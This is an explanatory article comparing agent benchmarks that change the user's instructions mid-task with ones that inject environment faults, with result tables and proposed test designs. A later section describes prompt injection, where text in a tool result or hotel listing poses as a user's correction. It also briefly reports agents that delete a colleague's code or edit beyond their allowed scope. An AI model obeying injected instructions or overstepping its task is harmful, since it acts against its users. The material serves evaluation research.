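Nobody has tested this combination. DynaRev suggests that the second step may bring most of the benefit and that the last step may be unnecessary for web tasks, while SWE-Shift suggests that the last step matters more for coding tasks. The third step should stay in either case, because if the old-town hotel refuses to cancel, the agent needs that record to tell the user before it pays for another room.

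## What instruction changes show that environment faults do not

Many robustness tests keep the user's request fixed and change the agent's environment. For example, a tool fails, a file changes or a hotel sells out. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, the environment changes on its own while the agent works. If such tests exposed the same weaknesses as instruction changes, testers would not need to script a user.

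Instruction changes probably test an agent differently from environment faults. An agent often has to discover an environment fault, but its goal stays the same. A user usually announces an instruction change, but the agent then has to decide which requirements, results and side effects still count. The agent can also continue with the old plan without getting an error message. For example, if the user changes destination, a booking site will still reserve a room in the original city.

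### Announced changes and silent ones

How the agent learns of a change is a separate matter from what has changed, and tests exist for all four combinations.

| | The agent receives a message | The agent has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The request changes | A user moves the hotel search to the airport | Users in Drift-Bench++ silently change their minds |
| The environment changes | A user in SWE-Touch edits the code and announces it | In SWE-Shift, information the agent relies on goes out of date |

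Even when SWE-Shift discloses a requirement, the agent may have to look it up. In one such scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on SymPy, a mathematics library, and finished without querying the current requirements. This failure is weak evidence of how the model handles a requirement it knows about.

The two kinds of change differ more clearly in how they affect the agent's own tests. Suppose an agent has written a test that reproduces the bug it has to fix. If someone's faulty edit brings the bug back, the agent can detect it by rerunning the test. After a goal revision, the test may be out of date. In one SWE-Shift scenario, the original request is to make Pylint, a program that looks for faults in Python code, turn off its search for duplicate code when a certain setting is zero. The revised request is that Pylint must not even read the input in that case. A repair that only turns off the search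 could still pass every test written for the original request.

An instruction change therefore tests whether the agent updates what it counts as success. Some environment changes test this too. For example, if a colleague adds a function that the agent should keep, the original tests won't detect its deletion, as with the shared function that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted.

### Results by kind of change

SWE-Shift comes closest to a direct comparison, because Huang and colleagues tested 12 families of change with the same design. The table gives some of their figures for paired success, which normally requires the agent to succeed both with and without the change.

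| What changes | Systems at zero, out of 17 | Some of the higher scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A tool or session | 17 | none |
| Evidence goes out of date | 17 | none |
| Running processes and resources | 16 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro 0.6 |
| A hidden requirement comes to light | 13 | Claude Fable 5.1 16.2, GPT-6 Astra 14.9 |
| An external action has an unexpected outcome | 13 | GPT-6 Astra 22.1, GLM-5.3-Flash 18.5 |
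| A colleague changes code that the agent's target depends on | not given | GPT-6 Astra 57.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 39.3 |
| The user adds code where the agent is working | not given | Kimi-K3 63.5, Claude Fable 5.1 60.8 |

Instruction changes are not always harder for agents than environment faults. 13 systems failed when new requirements were disclosed, but all 17 failed when tools changed and when evidence was outdated. Code edits by other people were much easier for at least some systems.

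The study's text gives no percentages for corrective feedback or goal revisions, but the overall scores limit what they can be. The overall score is the average of 12 family scores, so Kimi-K3's 8.20% means its family scores add up to 98.4. The user's code edits account for 63.5, which leaves 34.9 for the other 11 families combined. Kimi-K3 therefore did much better with the user's code edits than with either corrections or goal revisions. The same calculation gives no useful limit for the strongest systems, because their overall scores are too high.

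An agent can score zero even if it handles the change well, because a paired success also requires it to succeed in the undisturbed continuation. In the published cases, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the undisturbed continuation in both scenarios with changed tools and both with outdated evidence, so none of these four could have counted as a paired success.

Strict scoring also contributes to the zeros. In another version of the joblib task from scikit-learn, the agent's source of information about the task went out of date. The agent switched back to the current source, then added joblib correctly and passed the task checks. The verifier still failed the run because the agent had never fetched anything from that source and had edited more than it was allowed to.

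*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares disturbances from users with those from tools. User noise includes contradictions, irrelevant details and off-topic remarks, while tool noise includes failed calls and wrong or incomplete results. The table shows the results averaged over 25 model configurations.

| Benchmark | No noise (%) | User noise (%) | Tool noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
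| τ²-bench | 63.6 | 56.5 | 41.8 |
| VitaBench | 41.4 | 33.5 | 31.8 |

On τ²-bench, tool noise did more damage than user noise in every configuration. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often repair a garbled request from general knowledge, but can't guess a fact that only the tool could supply. This is plausible, but no common scale relates a failed search to a contradictory message, and on VitaBench the gap nearly disappears. The task's objective also stays fixed even when users seem to change their minds, so the results don't show how either kind of noise compares with a real change of goal.

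### The same repair under two changes

SWE-Shift's 24 published cases allow a closer comparison than the family scores because they cover 12 repair tasks, each with two different changes. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted every case. For two tasks, one change affected the code or its surroundings, the other affected the requirements, and the agent succeeded both times when nothing changed.

One of these tasks was to repair Fluentd, a log collector, so that closed connections no longer caused errors during shutdown. In the environment version, a new worker process replaced the old one partway through. The agent's repair then accepted an acknowledgement meant for the old worker. In the instruction version, a reviewer asked for expected connection closures to appear only in the debugging log. The agent added the logging, but its code no longer treated a missing acknowledgement as a failed delivery.

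The other task was a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. In the environment version, the agent deleted the colleague's function. In the instruction version, it met a newly disclosed requirement but failed a preservation check. All four disturbed runs failed a preservation check, which is evidence that environment faults can also reveal whether an agent can tell what to preserve.

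A third pair, on the astronomy library Astropy, had a different result. When a maintainer added code around the faulty function, the agent kept the addition and completed the repair. When a cancellation arrived after an external service had already acted, the agent reversed the service's action but failed the checks on the code. Huang and colleagues class the cancellation as an environment change, although it also reflects a change in what someone wants.

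Single cases like these are weak evidence. On three of the other tasks, the agent's runs without a change succeeded in one scenario and failed in the other.

### A user who edits the code and is wrong

SWE-Touch combines both kinds of disturbance, since a simulated user edits the code and sends a message about it. Tan and colleagues chose where to place the edits by finding lines that three models had all read or changed while attempting the repair. GPT 5.5 then wrote a small, plausible edit based on a mistaken belief about the task. The edits to the 200 main tasks averaged seven changed lines.

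The researchers checked that each edit left the task unsolved. For 150 of the 192 edits, they also confirmed that the code still failed when they added the reference repair to the edited code. For the other 42, the reference repair no longer fitted the edited code. The remaining eight tasks had no suitable edit, so the agent received only messages.

The harness tries up to three times to insert the edit when the agent reaches the relevant code. GPT-4o words the messages. The user believes the edit is right, asks the agent to build on it, and eventually insists that the agent stop reverting it.

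The two strongest models lost little, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%. MiniMax M2.7 fell from 76.5% to 62.7%, which moved it from third place to eighth, and Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. The faulty edits lowered the average success of seven models by 7.2 points. The harmless edits mentioned earlier, each a small part of the correct repair, barely changed that average.

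A further experiment separated the message from the edit. Each figure is the percentage of 200 tasks solved in one run.

| Model | Undisturbed | Message only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 66.5 | 69.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 67.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Average | 75.6 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 71.0 |

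The edit caused nearly all the damage, and announcing it didn't help. But the announcement was misleading because it presented the edit as correct. Tan and colleagues didn't test a neutral message, such as "I changed this function, please check it", which might well help.

Of 526 runs in which a model failed a task it had solved undisturbed, 63.3% ended with the user's faulty code still active. Opus 4.8 kept that code in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it with something else that was wrong.

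An agent that keeps the code may have noticed the problem and still obeyed the user, who explicitly asked for it. The verifier counts this as failure because the original issue still defines success. In a test of instruction changes, the user's latest message normally takes priority. An agent that always defers to the user would therefore do well there and badly in SWE-Touch, even if it noticed every change in both. A tester who combines the two should say in the opening request whether the issue or the user's later messages take priority, for example that the issue's requirements stand unless the user explicitly withdraws them.

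### Who sent the instruction

An agent should change course when its user asks, but not when similar instructions appear on a web page or in a tool's output. Text planted there to redirect an agent is called a prompt injection. One principle in *AgentSecBench* (2026) is that untrusted content must not change the trusted task.

An agent can't tell from wording alone whether a changed instruction comes from the user or was injected. The injected text in *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reads like a small correction to the user's request, such as a different date, but it arrives in a tool result. The harness therefore has to mark clearly which messages come from the user.

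In one SWE-Touch run, Claude Opus 4.8 was repairing the code behind Django's web forms when the user's messages arrived. The agent dismissed them as text injected into "that output", which suggests that they had reached it together with the output of a command. It then wrote a correct repair but did not notice that the harness had inserted the user's code into the file three times. The agent left that code in place, and the final tests failed.

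*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), a study of personal agents that adapt to feedback, comes closest to testing both sides. In one task, a file contains an instruction to create another file. The user either asks only what the file says, or also asks the agent to complete the task described in it. The instruction is the same in both cases, but the agent should act on it only in the second. However, the user makes this clear in the opening request, not in the middle of a run. *RAISED* (2026) describes a benchmark that mixes legitimate instructions from third parties with malicious ones, which also differs from a user changing the request.

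None of these tests delivers the same mid-task change once from the user and once inside a tool result. Such a test would be simple to build for the hotel agent. From one saved point, the user writes "I'd rather be near the airport" in one continuation, and the sentence appears in a hotel listing in the other. The score could be

D = P(agent switches | user's message) − P(agent switches | hotel listing).

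A perfect agent scores 1, while an agent that either obeys all such sentences or ignores them all scores 0. A tester who measured only the first probability would mistake an agent that obeys every such sentence for an adaptable one.

### When an agent passes one kind of test and fails the other

If an agent copes with failed tools and altered files but not with changed requests, it can evidently revise a plan, so its failures probably have another cause. It may still be judging success by the original request. It may also have distrusted the message or received it too late, or the new request may be harder.

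The opposite result suggests an agent that follows messages but doesn't check its surroundings unless told to. This result also has other possible explanations. The verifier may have required a particular lookup, as in the joblib case, or the fault may have removed information that the agent couldn't recover by checking.

Ruling these out requires two changes that lead to the same correct result. The hotel user could begin with "Book the best-rated hotel in the old town, or near the airport if the old town is full." The tester then continues the run from one saved point in three ways:

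- **Changed request:** the user writes, "I'd rather be near the airport."
- **Announced fault:** the old-town hotels sell out, and the user writes, "I've just heard that the old town is full."
- **Silent fault:** the old-town hotels sell out, and the user writes nothing.

The changed request, the announced fault and the unannounced fault should all end with the same booking, so one verifier can judge them by the same rules. Comparing the two faults shows how much the announcement helps. The changed request and the announced fault both arrive as a message from the user, but after the changed request the booking site will still accept a reservation in the old town. If agents fail more often after the changed request, the likely reason is that nothing in the environment stops them from following the old plan.
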